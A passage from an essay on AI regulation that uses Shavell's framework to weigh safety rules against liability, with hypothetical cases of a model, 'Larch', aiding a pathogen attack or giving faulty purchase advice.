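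A legislator might combine the two limits by placing duties on developers before release and on users afterwards. This would cover much more than either limit alone. But if Larch had a rare fault that emerged only after months of use, the developer's duties would have ended, and no user would have the records needed to find it.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

Once a training-stage rule expires, the main legal restraint on the developer is the threat of having to pay for harm. Whether a limit is sensible therefore depends on how well that threat works. The economist Steven Shavell developed a way to answer such questions for accidents in general. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, compares safety rules with liability using four tests:

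1. **Knowledge.** If companies understand a risk better than the government does, liability has an advantage, because it lets them choose their own precautions.
2. **Ability to pay.** If the harm could exceed a company's assets, liability gives it too little reason to be careful.
3. **Chance of escaping suit.** Liability also fails if victims are unlikely to sue, for example because they can't tell who harmed them.
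4. **Administrative cost.** Liability costs little unless harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to be paid every year.

The results differ in two hypothetical cases. In one, a terrorist uses Larch to make a pathogen that causes $500 billion of harm. In the other, an update makes Larch recommend needless purchases, and 10 million users lose $20 each, or $200 million in total.

| Test | Pathogen | Needless purchases |
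|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Mixed: the developer knows the model best, but a government may know more about terrorists and weapons | Mixed: the developer can see the pattern in its records, while each user sees only a few conversations |
| Ability to pay | Favours rules, because the harm exceeds the company's assets | Favours liability, because a large company can pay |
| Chance of escaping suit | Mixed: victims have every reason to sue, but may be unable to prove which model the terrorist used | Favours rules, because hardly anyone will notice the loss or sue over it |
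| Administrative cost | Mixed: lawsuits cost nothing if no attack happens, but supervising a few developers is also fairly cheap | Probably favours rules, because one test costs less than many lawsuits |

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) finds that developers have much better information and expertise than regulators, and may struggle to pass some of it on even when the law requires them to. This gap favors liability in both cases, and is also a reason to make developers justify their own precautions instead of following a detailed government list.

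#### The pathogen and the company's assets

Suppose the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000 during the time that people use Larch. The expected harm is

$500 billion ÷ 10,000 = $50 million.

If the company has $50 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, however bad the attack is. Its expected loss is only

$50 billion ÷ 10,000 = $5 million.

A $20 million safeguard that removes the risk would be well worth buying for society, but the company would save money without it. If the company also thinks it has an even chance of escaping liability, its expected loss falls to $2.5 million. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) uses the term "judgment-proof problem" for the limit on what an injurer can pay. Safety regulation is one standard response, because a company must obey a rule whatever its assets.

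Compulsory insurance could make more money available to pay claims and give the insurer a reason to check the company's precautions. But an insurer pays only when its customer is liable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) therefore concludes that insurers can control only the parts of an activity that liability law covers. If developers are not liable when others misuse their models, their insurers have no reason to worry about that misuse.

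The pathogen case therefore calls for rules set before the harm occurs, though not necessarily before release. If Larch's weights are open, nearly all of the safety measures the rules require have to happen before the company publishes the weights. If Larch instead runs on the company's servers, each new tool can increase the danger, and a rule can require a new assessment whenever the company adds one.

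#### The purchases and the missing lawsuits

Suppose the company could have caught the faulty update with a $2 million test. The test would have been worthwhile, because the harm was a hundred times larger. But if a lawsuit costs $5,000, nobody will sue over $20, so the company has no financial reason to run the test. Shavell (2008) uses the same proportions to show how a legal system can have too few lawsuits. If victims could credibly threaten to sue, the company would prevent the harm and no lawsuit would be necessary.

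A class action or a state attorney general can combine the losses into one case. If there is a 5% chance that such a case is brought and recovers the full $200 million, the company expects to pay $10 million, and the $2 million test becomes worthwhile. This is the best evidence for the view that existing law can take over after release, since even an occasional lawsuit may be enough. But if the chance falls below 1%, the company saves money by skipping the test. Courts can compensate by raising damages. At a 5% chance, they would have to multiply damages by 20, to $4 billion, to make the expected payment equal to the harm.

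Causation is also hard to prove. *The Comparative Efficacy of Tort Law and Regulation* (Dewees, 1992) applies Shavell's tests to pollution, which also does a little harm to many people. If a factory's pollution raises the rate of lung cancer by a third, it adds one case to every three that would have occurred anyway. The chance that it caused any particular patient's cancer is then one in four. Courts traditionally require a chance above 50%, so no patient can win, although the factory caused a quarter of the cases. A user who blamed Larch for an unwise purchase would face the same difficulty, because people also make unwise purchases without a chatbot's advice.

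Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate victims. Shavell (2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. At that rate, compensating Larch's users in full would add at least $200 million in legal costs, a hundred times the price of the test. A class action might be cheaper because it replaces many separate cases.

A training-stage rule would probably do little about these purchases, because an update introduced the fault after release. A duty to test important updates would address the problem more directly.

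#### Using both

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, a 2023 academic paper, proposes making liability the main way of controlling AI and dividing it between developers and deployers according to the source of the harm. Each would then have a reason to fix the problems it controls, and deployers would not have to pay for faults they couldn't have found. But a company would still have too little reason to prevent a disaster that caused more damage than its assets could cover.

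*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that combining regulation and liability is generally better than relying on either alone, because they fail for different reasons. Regulators know too little about the risk, while companies that cause harm sometimes escape lawsuits or can't pay the damages. A minimum standard can make every company take basic precautions, and the threat of liability can encourage companies that know of better precautions to take them.

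The combination works only if victims can prove what happened. ARI points out that the record of a model's training is often the only evidence of what went wrong, and Larch's later updates and conversations may be just as important. A training-stage rule that let the company delete its records at release would weaken the lawsuits meant to take the rule's place.
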